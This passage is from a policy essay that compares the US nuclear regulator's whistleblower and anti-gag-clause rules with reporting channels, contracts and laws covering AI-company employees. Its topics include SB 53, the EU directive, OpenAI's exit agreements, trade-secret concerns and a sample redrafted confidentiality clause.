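The employee concerns program is for people who do not want to use either of these routes. It can take reports through walk-in visits, a hotline or a drop box. The NRC discusses where to put the office, because employees have to be able to find it but may not want colleagues to see them going in. The company should screen and rank concerns from the program like any others. Otherwise, it could treat a frightened employee's report as a personnel matter and fail to fix the reported problem, such as a cracked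 pipe support.

The NRC recommends giving people who raise concerns feedback during the review and at the end, in a form that also works for those who want to stay anonymous. It also recommends an appeal process. One model is the "differing professional opinion", a formal statement by someone whose professional judgment conflicts with the prevailing view or a management decision.

AI companies could copy this appeal with little adjustment. A researcher who thinks a test understates what a model can do is usually disagreeing with colleagues about evidence, and a hotline designed for fraud and harassment is poorly suited to resolving that. The corrective action program would need more adjustment. Software companies already track faults, but an ordinary bug tracker shows who filed each report and often ranks faults by their effect on the product. A safety version would need its own ranking and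 a way to hide the reporter's name.

### How the NRC handles a report

A worker can call the NRC's hotline, send an email or speak to any NRC employee, including the resident inspector stationed at the plant. According to the NRC's brochure for workers, staff ask what the concern is, when the problem arose, whether the worker saw it personally, and which records or other people could confirm it. They also ask whether the worker has told a supervisor or the employee concerns program, and what was wrong with the response, but the worker doesn't have to answer every question.

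Whoever receives the report should pass it to an allegation coordinator within five days. Under the NRC's 2024 directive, a review board normally meets within 30 days after the report arrives, or as soon as possible if the danger is urgent. The board includes a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other responsible official. It judges how much each concern matters for safety, then assigns the work and sets completion dates. If the regional office lacks the right expertise, it can ask specialists at headquarters for help.

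The reporter normally receives a letter within 30 days that restates the concern, so they can correct any misunderstanding. If the review takes longer than six months, the NRC sends a status letter, and the board normally meets again then and about every four months after that. The reporter receives a final report at the end. The watchdog group POGO criticised an earlier version of these procedures for involving reporters at the beginning and end of an investigation but not enough in between. It credited the point to Billie Garde, a lawyer who has represented nuclear whistleblowers.

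When someone reports a technical concern to the NRC, the agency often asks the company to evaluate it. The NRC withholds the reporter's name and tries to tell the reporter beforehand so that they can object. This is efficient because the company has the records and the staff, but the company is then investigating itself and can try to guess who complained.

To make it harder to guess who raised a concern, the NRC neither confirms nor denies that a particular person has made a report, and inspectors write up the issue without mentioning that anyone reported it. A worker who still fears being identified can request a formal confidentiality agreement, although the agency does not routinely grant one. Even with an agreement, confidentiality can still be lost, for example if a court orders disclosure or if the NRC withdraws it because the worker discussed the matter with the media.

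According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program*, when a concern could reveal a security weakness across the industry, staff do not give the person who raised it specific details of their evaluation. Anyone dissatisfied with the process or the answers can contact the NRC's allegation advisor, who oversees the program. An AI regulator would need to withhold similar details when a report concerns biological weapons or cyberattacks. It should still tell the person who made the report that someone competent has examined it, or they may assume that nobody has.

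### How much nuclear workers use these channels

The NRC received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. These cover reactors, other users of nuclear material and their suppliers, and some came from the public or from companies reporting on their own staff. Over five years, the share of reactor allegations that the agency substantiated ranged from 18 percent, in 2024, to 26 percent. An AI office should therefore expect to spend most of its time on reports it cannot confirm.

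The Saint Lucie plant in Florida shows how the routes depend on one another. During 2024, inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments, who felt free to raise concerns, though most were hesitant to use the employee concerns program. Separate interviews with about 75 people in the operations department found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern up their chain of command because of how senior managers had behaved. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 21 outside allegations about the plant in 2024, compared with 4 in 2023 and 3 in 2025. People seem to have taken concerns to the NRC that they were no longer raising through the company's own channels.

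### What California requires

Under SB 53, a large developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report the breaches and dangers the act covers. LawAI thinks other employees can most likely use it too, but only to report violations of law.

The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation and any response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom the report accuses. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing once a year.

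The monthly update is better than anything the NRC promises. Some companies may satisfy it by saying each month only that the investigation continues, but even those messages would give an employee evidence of delay. The quarterly briefing is also valuable, because directors who have seen a warning cannot easily claim later that nobody told them. LawAI regards the briefing as a check on the reporting process.

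The act leaves the rest of the process to the company. It does not require the company to rank reports by danger, finish investigations by a certain date, or offer an appeal. The investigator could be a subordinate of the manager who made the disputed decision. A quarterly briefing is too slow if the model is due for release next week. A legislature could fix most of this by requiring an initial ranking within a few days, an investigator from outside the reporting line, and a route to the board for people who reject the answer to their report.

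Covered employees can also report concerns outside the company, to a federal authority or to California's attorney general, who has a whistleblower hotline. But the section protecting reports of danger does not name the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives the companies' incident reports, so an employee who tells that office about a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. It is safer to start with the attorney general, who can forward the report to that office.

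California has not yet published any figures on this. The attorney general's first annual report on covered employees' disclosures is due in January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals. By comparison, the NRC updates its statistics monthly and lists them by site.

### What companies say they do

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Employees can take concerns to managers, to the legal or human resources teams, or to the integrity hotline, where they can remain anonymous. The policy also recognises their right to report to government agencies.

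Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, has a narrower channel. In the October 2024 version, the company promised a process for staff to anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it. Reports about that executive's own conduct could go to the board.

Publishing a policy lets employees, job applicants and regulators compare it with what the company does. But the channels are still internal, and the company can rewrite them. The right-to-warn signatories wanted reports to go automatically to an independent organisation with the expertise to judge them, and neither policy provides for this.

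### The European route

The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously, and the AI Office can still send them questions and updates through an encrypted inbox.

At first the tool offered secrecy without full legal protection. On 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive began to apply to breaches of the AI Act. The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and LawAI notes that it also protects family members, which SB 53 does not. People who report anonymously are protected if they are later identified.

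The table compares the NRC's procedures with the minimum that California and the EU require of a company's own channel.

| Step | NRC | SB 53 internal process | EU directive, company channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | Normally within 30 days | No deadline | Within 7 days |
| Ranking by danger | Review board | Not required | Not required |
| Later feedback | Status letter after 6 months, then a final report | Every month | Within 3 months of the acknowledgement |
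| If the reporter is dissatisfied | Agency's allegation advisor | No appeal | Outside authority |

The directive protects reports of breaches of law, so it shares some of the gaps in section 50.7, the NRC's ban on retaliation. It also works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office but would probably struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

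### Anonymous or confidential

Nobody knows who sent an anonymous report, whereas the recipient of a confidential report knows the sender's name and promises to keep it secret. The right-to-warn signatories and California's legislators chose anonymity for the internal channel. The NRC accepts anonymous reports but prefers to know the sender's name.

The NRC prefers that people who report concerns give their names, so that it can follow up with them. In 2024 someone complained anonymously that workers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were afraid to speak up. The complaint was too vague to evaluate, and the NRC had nobody to ask for details. Anonymous reports are among the least common that the agency receives, which suggests that most nuclear workers who contact it trust it with their names. Employees of AI companies have had no comparable agency with which to build that trust.

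Anonymity can also make it harder for an employee to prove retaliation later, because the manager may plausibly deny knowing who made the report.

A two-way system removes the problem of unanswered questions. The NRC can agree on a code phrase with an anonymous caller, who repeats it when calling back, and the EU tool's inbox serves the same purpose. SB 53's monthly updates practically require something similar, since a company cannot update someone it cannot reach. An AI company should offer such a system and also let employees give their names in confidence to an outside office. Someone could then start anonymously and identify themselves later, once the recipient had shown it was taking the concern seriously.

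### When only a few people know

Neither anonymity nor confidentiality protects reporters well if the facts in a report reveal who made it. Suppose six people have seen a test in which an unreleased model helped with a dangerous pathogen. Two of them ran the test and one has been arguing with managers about it. If the board receives an anonymous report describing the result, the managers will have a good idea who wrote it. They may also be able to check which employees opened the file.

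The NRC does not publish allegation statistics for most users of nuclear material outside the reactor industry, because an employer with a small workforce could more easily work out who had complained. California will face a similar problem in its annual report, since there are so few frontier developers that even a statewide total might identify one of them.

An outside office can avoid revealing that it received a report by asking about the problem as part of a broader inquiry. It could request every biological test result from the past six months instead of only the pathogen test, or wait and ask about that test at a scheduled review. The NRC's inspectors do something similar when they examine a problem without revealing that a worker reported it. For this to work, the agency must question companies often enough that one more question looks normal. If the attorney general contacts a developer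 only after someone has complained, the developer will know from the first letter that there is an informant.

Companies can make it harder to identify who raised a concern by letting more people see safety results, which also gives more people a chance to notice mistakes. For security, details of dangerous capabilities should not circulate widely, so a reasonable compromise is to share the conclusions broadly and restrict access to the methods. For the six people in the example, though, the main protection has to be the ban on retaliation. A company that tells them their report will be anonymous should also tell them that colleagues may still guess who made it.

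### Whether employees should go to the company first

When employees report a concern internally first, the company can stop a test or delay a release the same day, and confidential information stays in-house. The NRC prefers this order but does not require it for protection against retaliation. SB 53 and the EU directive also let employees choose whether to report internally or externally first.

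A strict rule that employees must raise concerns with the company first would be a mistake for AI. It would give managers time to identify the reporter and restrict access to the evidence, and an employee who misjudged whether the internal process had finished could lose protection. The right-to-warn signatories were willing to use an approved process first, but they wanted it to include regulators and an independent organisation from the start.

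Companies can earn the first report by responding well, as Millstone did once it had rebuilt its employee concerns program.

### Who outside the company can judge a report

An NRC review board can draw on reactor engineers, inspectors who already work at the plant, and the agency's files on the design. In California, LawAI wrote in January 2026, both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services needed access to specialised expertise. It added that the emergency office had no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, the attorney general had no clear mandate to intervene unless someone had broken the law, and no federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks.

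An office that received the report about the pathogen test would need a biologist to decide whether the model's answers were dangerous, and someone who understands AI evaluations to judge whether the test was realistic. Both would want the full transcripts, and probably access to the model, since a short description could easily exaggerate or understate the result. The office would also need secure systems, because the evidence might itself help someone make a weapon. It would need to do all this before the release date.

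Few offices could justify keeping such a team just to wait for reports. The NRC receives a few hundred a year from an entire industry, and a handful of AI developers would probably generate far fewer. Putting the reporting office inside a body that already tests models makes more sense.

The federal officials who assess frontier models before release are one candidate for receiving staff complaints, but they currently depend on voluntary cooperation, and companies might share less with officials who also handled those complaints. Independent evaluators such as METR have much of the expertise, but they rely on developers for access and cannot compel anyone to answer, and SB 53 does not list them among the recipients to whom employees can safely disclose a danger. If one of the three December 2026 proposals in Congress passes, the regulator it would create could combine expertise with legal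 powers.

In the meantime, California could have the attorney general receive reports and protect the people who make them, while a small panel of outside specialists, bound to secrecy and free of financial ties to developers, judges the technical content. SB 53 already lets the attorney general send employees' reports to the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Naming the specialists in advance and setting a deadline for their first opinion would be much faster than looking for an expert after an urgent report has arrived.

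### When going public is protected

The right-to-warn signatories wanted protection for publishing confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. SB 53 does not provide this, because it protects disclosures to government authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public.

The EU directive comes closer. It protects people who go public if they have first reported to an outside authority, with or without telling the company, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit, which for an authority is three months, or six in justified cases. People can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or that an outside report would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success.

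With a deadline, employees can tell when the official channels have failed, a question the signatories had left open. The exception for imminent danger is just as necessary, because a company could train and release a model before the authority has to reply.

AI companies reasonably worry about public disclosure, because a regulator can keep a trade secret or a dangerous technique confidential, but nobody can remove it from the internet once it spreads. An American law could adopt the European conditions and protect employees only when they disclose information that the public needs to understand the danger. The law would then protect an employee who revealed that a company had released a model knowing that its biological safeguards failed, but not one who published instructions for getting around them.

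## Removing gag clauses while protecting trade secrets

A reporting channel is little help to an employee who has signed a contract that forbids using it. Employers have put gag clauses into employment contracts, severance agreements and legal settlements. The nuclear industry had this problem in the 1980s, and the NRC responded with a short, unusually strict rule.

### The Comanche Peak settlement

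Joseph Macktal was an electrical foreman who raised safety questions about the two reactors being built at Comanche Peak, a nuclear plant in Texas. He complained to the Labor Department that the builder, Brown & Root, had forced him to quit for questioning its quality controls. In a January 1987 settlement, Macktal agreed not to testify voluntarily at the plant's licensing hearings. If subpoenaed, he had to tell Brown & Root immediately and take all reasonable steps to avoid testifying. In return, he got $15,000 and his lawyers got $20,000, according to The Washington Post's *NRC Did Not Object to Contractor Buying Whistle-Blower's Silence* (1989).

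The NRC was slow to object. In December 1988, the commissioners wrote that they saw no violation of federal law or NRC regulations in the deal. By then the plant's owner, TU Electric, had also agreed to try to settle whistleblowers' claims for up to $5.5 million in total. A Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on whether the owner's settlements were "silence-for-money" agreements (Korosec, *Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts*, 1989). In the week before the hearing, the NRC warned plant operators that such terms were unacceptable and possibly illegal. Its executive director gave companies until 31 July to report any they had (The Washington Post, *Nuclear Workers' Silence Probed*, 1989).

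The Commission published its final rule, which is section 50.7(f) for power reactors, on 21 March 1990. Agreements that affect an employee's pay or conditions of work, including settlements of retaliation complaints, may not contain a term that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity. The National Whistleblower Center's *Joe Macktal* credits Macktal's case with the ban, but whistleblower lawyers founded the center, and the Senate's interest in the other settlements probably mattered too.

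Two months after the rule appeared, the NRC's staff reported on their inquiry into Macktal's deal, in which they had needed a federal court order to interview him. According to Taylor's *Completed OI Investigation Regarding Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root* (1990), the investigators found no illegal conduct by the company, and Macktal raised no safety issue that was new to the staff. Apparently, no safety information had been withheld because of the clause. The rule still makes sense, because a regulator cannot know what is being withheld under such a clause until the person who signed it talks.

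Brown & Root later argued that the disputed paragraph was moot and unenforceable. The Secretary of Labor rejected this argument in *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), calling it no more than a prediction of what a court might do. An employee deciding whether to call a regulator has to make the same prediction, usually without a lawyer, and faces the consequences if it is wrong.

### How the NRC applies the rule

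Because the rule uses the word "discourage", a clause can break it by making employees less likely to talk to the NRC, even if they remain free to do so.

In 2024, the NRC cited Holtec, which owns the closed Indian Point plant in New York, over its severance agreements. The agreements restricted departing employees from testifying voluntarily in proceedings that could damage the company, and required them to tell Holtec about any subpoena, call, letter or inquiry from a government agency. *Feds* (Zambito, 2024) reports that at least seven union members signed between July 2022 and December 2023. The NRC objected that the signers could not have a back-and-forth conversation with the agency without informing Holtec. It issued the citation even though it found no evidence that the terms had stopped anyone from reporting a problem. Holtec said it had corrected the wording for future agreements.

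The NRC also suspected that Holtec used the same language at other sites, because it seemed to be part of the company's standard documents. Many gag clauses probably survive because lawyers copy old templates and nobody compares them with the rule.

To reach the people who write the templates, the NRC (1998) sent all licence holders a notice reporting that the Labor Department had made several companies amend settlements. The NRC explained that licensees comply by adding a savings clause, a sentence stating that nothing in the agreement restricts protected activity. Such a clause is easy to add and check, but it may not reassure anyone if it appears on the last page of a long and threatening contract.

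If the NRC finds no forbidden terms in a mediated settlement, it drops the retaliation allegation. In its standard letter, the NRC tells the employee that the settlement does not affect any technical concern, which the agency will continue to pursue separately. An employee can therefore accept money to settle a dispute about a dismissal without ending the NRC's review of the underlying safety concern. AI legislation should likewise let employees settle retaliation claims while the regulator continues to pursue their safety concerns.

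The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) found that the NRC itself had no policy to ensure that its nondisclosure agreements included the anti-gag statement that federal law requires. As a result, the NRC could not enforce agreements on classified information against more than 1,800 employees who had joined before July 2013. Making an agreement unenforceable is a harsh penalty for a drafting mistake, and dangerous where the secrets are real, but it gives employers a strong reason to get the wording right.

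### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been giving departing employees an agreement that banned them from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke its terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. In a passage quoted on the blog of Willison, a software developer, Piper wrote that this equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

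Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign. He told Vox that he quit because he gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. The forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* praised him for taking on no new confidentiality obligations when he left. Kokotajlo later estimated that the equity he thought he was giving up had made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. His refusal did not leave him entirely free to speak, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

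Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

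Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. Under one separation letter, quoted in part by the blogger Hasnain, a departing employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. Kwon had signed that letter, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Altman's signature was on other company documents containing the equity terms. A signature does not prove that an executive read every clause. Vox also found two cases in which OpenAI's long, complicated termination documents expired after seven days, leaving the employee little time to find a lawyer. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* highlighted these tactics.

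OpenAI reversed course on 23 May, writing to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement terms from its standard exit documents and release former staff from existing ones, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering most past employees.

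Even after OpenAI released one former employee from a non-disparagement agreement, the duty to keep the agreement secret still seemed to apply. The employee, whose account appears in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, could criticise the company but apparently could not disclose the earlier restriction. The employee wrote to the human resources department for permission to disclose it and got it, but others may not have asked.

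On 1 July, lawyers for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The letter followed a formal complaint and asked the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The alleged restrictions covered more than public criticism. The whistleblowers said that employees had to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities and had to waive their right to whistleblower awards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

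A month later Senator Grassley, who went on to introduce the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced (Grassley, 2024). A low number in answer to the second question would be hard to interpret, because few employees will ask their employer for permission to report it.

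### Why equity gives AI companies more leverage

Utilities pay their engineers mainly in salaries and pensions. Federal law protects most vested pensions from forfeiture, so an engineer who leaves a reactor site and then criticises it will still collect the pension. At technology companies, equity often outweighs a lower starting salary, as Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) notes. Contracts the company wrote largely determine what happens to that equity after the employee leaves.

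A private company also influences when its employees can sell their shares. They may have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell to investors, and the company can decide who takes part. A former employee may hold valuable shares for years but depend on the company's goodwill to sell any of them, so even an unwritten threat of exclusion can keep them quiet.

The sums at stake are also much larger. Brown & Root paid $15,000 for Macktal's promise. OpenAI offered its departing employees no new money, only the chance to keep equity that had already vested.

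Section 50.7(f) would cover a contract like OpenAI's because it applies to any agreement that affects compensation. It would less clearly cover a company that left a critic out of the next tender offer without relying on a written term, and the critic would have to prove retaliation. An AI rule should therefore state that neither vested equity nor the chance to sell it may depend on silence. Employees who reveal a serious safety failure may still reduce the value of their own shares, and no rule can remove that conflict of interest.

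### What American law already forbids

The SEC's rule is the closest existing law to section 50.7(f). It prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about possible securities law violations, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can therefore break the rule without having silenced anyone. The National Law Review describes a $265,000 penalty in 2016 against a publicly traded company whose severance agreement made employees waive any award for reporting to the SEC. Private companies must also follow the rule, because its prohibition is worded as "no person" may take such action.

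The SEC rule's weakness for AI is that it covers only possible violations of securities law. An employee who thinks the company has misled investors about a model's safety can rely on it, but one who has found that the model can help make a pathogen may have nothing to tell the SEC.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which applies across industries, protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local government official. The disclosure must be solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements or in a policy those agreements refer to. In a federal trade secrets case, an employer cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from an employee it did not notify.

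This protection is useful but has gaps. It requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not clearly help an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. It protects the disclosure but does not authorise breaking into files to get the evidence. Read literally, it also blocks only claims under trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. A court might refuse to enforce the contract on grounds of public policy, but the employee could not be sure of that before speaking.

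Under SB 53, *California § 1107.1* (2025) forbids a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that "prevents" a covered employee from making a protected report. Among internal reports, the ban covers those made to someone with authority over the employee or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A second clause bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by California's general whistleblower law.

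California's word "prevents" covers less than the NRC's "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage". Holtec required employees to tell it about calls from the government, but did not prevent them from answering. A California court might accept the same requirement from an AI company, although it could reasonably find that employees who must tell the company about a report are prevented from making it confidentially.

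The ban also protects only some workers. In the statute, the contract ban applies to covered employees, who are mainly safety staff, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) summarises it as a protection for "employees". Others have to rely on the general law. As the digest of *SB 53* describes it, that law's ban mentions rules, regulations and policies but not contracts. SB 53 also does not mention former employees. OpenAI gave people up to 60 days to sign, and a company could argue that someone who signs a month after leaving is no longer an employee of any kind. The legislature could close these gaps with a short amendment.

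The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prevent any contract, policy or condition of employment from waiving the rights it creates. It would also make arbitration agreements unenforceable against retaliation claims. Employers often require employees to agree in advance to arbitration, a private hearing before someone the parties hire instead of a judge. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, employees could not be forced into arbitration or mediation first and would keep the right to a jury trial. This would also help other employees, because a public trial can reveal a pattern that a series of private hearings would hide. SB 53 has no such provision on arbitration, and federal arbitration law would probably stop California from adding one.

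Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a line of industry-specific laws that includes the nuclear statute. However, the bill handles gag clauses differently from the NRC, relying on a non-waiver clause. A company that tries to enforce a gag clause in court would lose, but it would not be punished for putting the clause in the contract, where it can frighten people who never consult a lawyer. This is why Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add a penalty modelled on the SEC's rule, and the Labor Department's answer to Brown & Root supports their proposal.

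### The trade secret objection

AI companies have good reasons for strict confidentiality. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training a frontier model, and the resulting weights can be copied. A thief who steals a reactor's design still has to build the reactor, whereas stolen weights are a working model as soon as the thief finds enough computers to run them. The thief can then train away the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. If the thief is a hostile government, the loss is a security problem for everyone else as well.

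Some training methods are easy to steal because they can be described in an email. A few sentences about which approach worked, or which expensive approach failed, could save a rival months of work. Safety evidence often contains such information. For example, to show that a test understates what a model can do, an employee might have to explain how colleagues got it to perform better.

A legal exception for whistleblowers could also attract people who are not whistleblowers. An engineer about to join a competitor might download thousands of files and, if caught, say they were evidence for a regulator. A foreign intelligence service could tell a recruit to use the same excuse. Honest employees can also put trade secrets at risk by keeping evidence on a personal laptop.

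The government may not be a safe place for secrets either. An agency that received confidential reports from every frontier developer would hold a collection that no single company has, and its staff might later work for one of those companies. A company that distrusts the agency may show sensitive results to fewer employees, leaving fewer people able to notice a problem.

These arguments justify strict limits on what employees can copy and whom they can tell, but not OpenAI's ban on criticism, which applied even to someone who revealed no confidential information. They also don't justify keeping a contract's existence secret or requiring employees to get a company's permission before reporting it to the authorities. Strict secrecy can even make theft easier if it stops employees from reporting that a model's weights are poorly protected. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would specifically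 protect those reports.

### How the NRC handles sensitive information

The NRC routinely receives information it cannot publish, including manufacturers' designs and details of plants' defenses against attack. It deals with this by separating what it may see from what the public may see.

The NRC's letter to Holtec, *Holtec Decommissioning International, LLC, Indian Point Energy Center* (2025), shows how this works. It announced that an investigation into security matters at Indian Point had found two violations. The public letter gives the dates of the investigation and the violations' severity level, and notes that the company had dealt with any vulnerability. The findings are in two enclosures that the NRC did not publish. It sent copies with the enclosures to the company's security managers and a New York state agency. The NRC told Holtec to mark its reply the same way if it contained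 security details.

A company that wants the NRC to withhold trade secrets from the public normally has to mark the material and submit an affidavit explaining why. The company therefore has to justify secrecy document by document. An AI regulator would need the same rule, because a developer could otherwise label everything confidential.

When a company's application to change its licence contains sensitive information, the NRC can issue an order that lets potential challengers request conditional access to the documents. An AI agency could use a similar procedure to let an independent specialist examine a test result without publishing it.

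### Whether the same split would work for AI

The NRC's approach addresses most of the trade-secret objection for test results. If an employee reports that an unreleased model helped with a pathogen, the regulator can keep the transcripts and the testers' methods secret, and the company loses no competitive advantage as long as they stay secret. California has already taken one step toward this confidentiality by exempting covered employees' reports from its public records law.

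A regulator will sometimes need information about a company's training methods, for example if an employee believes that a training technique teaches a model to deceive its testers. But the regulator does not need full details of the method to start an investigation. The employee could describe the problem and identify the relevant documents, and the regulator could then demand them from the company through a secure channel. Employees would also be less tempted to download files. This procedure only works if the regulator has the power to demand documents and uses it before the company can alter or delete them. Until such a regulator exists, an employee may have to take some evidence to be believed.

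Model weights are the easiest case, because hardly any report requires disclosing them. Regulators who need to test a model can do so on the company's own computers. A law could therefore deny any whistleblower protection for copying or transferring weights, and employees would lose almost nothing.

The split cannot fix a regulator that fails to act. The public letter about Indian Point gives the severity level of Holtec's two violations but not which requirements the company broke, so a reader cannot check the NRC's rating. That may be acceptable for a closed power plant overseen by an experienced agency. But if an inexperienced AI office decided not to act on a warning about a model that hundreds of millions of people use, the same secrecy would protect the office from criticism. A regulator should at least publish how many reports it received, what general kind of danger each concerned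 and whether the company had to change anything.

### A sample clause and a redraft

The following clause is invented, but it combines terms like those reported at OpenAI and Holtec with a common arbitration requirement.

> The Employee will not disclose Confidential Information to anyone outside the Company, including a government agency, without the Company's written consent, and will tell the Company at once if an agency contacts the Employee. The Employee will never criticise the Company or reveal that this agreement exists. If the Employee breaks these terms, the Company may cancel the Employee's vested equity. An arbitrator will decide any dispute in private.

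The table shows how each law would treat these terms. The nuclear column would apply only if an AI regulator adopted a rule like section 50.7(f). The Defend Trade Secrets Act has no column because it does not void any of the terms. It gives the employee a defence if the company sues under trade secret law.

| Term | Rule like 50.7(f) | SEC rule | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
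| Consent before telling an agency | Void | Void for securities matters | Void for covered employees' protected reports | Void for protected reports |
| Telling the company about agency contacts | Void | Probably void for securities matters | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| No criticism | Void for protected reports only | Void for reports to the SEC only | Void for covered employees' protected reports only | Void for protected reports only |
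| Secrecy about the agreement | Void if it keeps the agreement from the regulator | Void if it keeps the agreement from the SEC | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Loss of vested equity | Void as a penalty for protected reports | Void as a penalty for reports to the SEC | Void for covered employees' protected reports, but doubtful after they leave | Void as a penalty for protected reports |
| Private arbitration | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Void for retaliation claims |

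None of these laws would void the entire ban on criticism, so an employee who told a newspaper that OpenAI was careless could still lose a large sum of money, even without revealing anything confidential. Legislators would have to separately ban clauses that forbid criticism, which the right-to-warn signatories asked companies to give up voluntarily.

A redraft could protect the company's secrets without any of these problems:

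> The Employee will keep Confidential Information secret during and after employment, except as follows. The Employee may report a safety concern or a possible violation of law to anyone in the Company with authority to act on it. The Employee may also report it in confidence to a government authority, a member of Congress or the Employee's own lawyer, without asking or telling the Company. These reports may include any Confidential Information that the Employee reasonably believes is relevant, but the Employee may not copy or transfer model weights. The Employee may criticise the Company publicly without revealing Confidential Information, and may show this agreement to anyone. Nothing the Employee says will affect vested equity or the right to sell it on the same terms as other holders. The Employee may take a retaliation claim to court.

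The redraft puts the permission to report immediately after the duty of secrecy, where an employee will see it. Federal law prescribes a statement for the government's own nondisclosure agreements, but that statement, which appears on the NRC's *Whistleblower Protection and Nondisclosure Agreements* page, is a less helpful model. It says that the agreement does not alter rights "created by existing statute or Executive Order" and then lists categories of communication, so a reader must already know the law to understand what it permits. A company using the redraft would also add the notice about trade secret immunity.

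Companies might object most to the sentence about equity, since it would let an employee who leaked a training method to a rival keep their shares. But the company could still sue for damages. It would have to prove in court that the employee had broken the agreement, instead of deciding that for itself and taking the shares.

A rule as broad as section 50.7(f) could leave even the ban on copying model weights open to challenge, so legislators should write an explicit exception for that ban into the law.

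Changing the standard agreement does not release people who signed the old one. In 1989 the NRC ordered nuclear companies to find and report existing restrictions within three months. A similar order would suit frontier AI because there are so few developers. A regulator could also require each developer to write to everyone who signed a banned term, telling them that it no longer applies and that they are free to discuss it.

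### Disclosures that remain unprotected

Under the redraft, as under all the laws in the table, an employee who gives confidential information to a journalist breaks the agreement, even if the information shows a serious danger and the regulator has ignored it. The legislature could change this by adding an exception like the European one for cases where official channels have failed. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities either, so an engineer in California who sends confidential test results to the EU's AI Office takes a risk.

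Private evaluators are a harder case. An employee who suspects that a test is misleading might learn most from an outside organisation such as METR, but none of these laws protects reports to private organisations. The trade secret objection is also stronger, because an evaluator may work with several competing developers and has no official duty of secrecy.

Evaluators can face gag clauses too. A developer that gives an outside organisation access to a model will usually want control over what that organisation publishes. Section 50.7(f) would not limit this control because the access agreement does not concern anyone's employment. An AI law should extend the ban to access agreements, at least so that evaluators can always take their findings to the regulator. Developers could also agree in advance on one or two evaluators, bound by confidentiality agreements, whom any employee may consult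 about a safety test without asking a manager first.

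## Judging whether a dismissal was retaliation

An AI company that gives up its gag clauses can still dismiss an employee for breaking its confidentiality rules. That may be the real reason or a pretext for punishing someone who raised a concern, and sometimes both motives are present. The NRC's 2005 guidance contains a short test for sorting these cases. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how well the test works when the facts are disputed.

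### The four questions

The NRC wrote the test for managers who are about to take action against an employee. An action is retaliation only if the answer to each question is yes:

1. Has the employee engaged in protected activity?
2. Is the company proposing an adverse action?
3. Does the company know about the protected activity?
4. Is there evidence that the company is proposing the action because of the activity?

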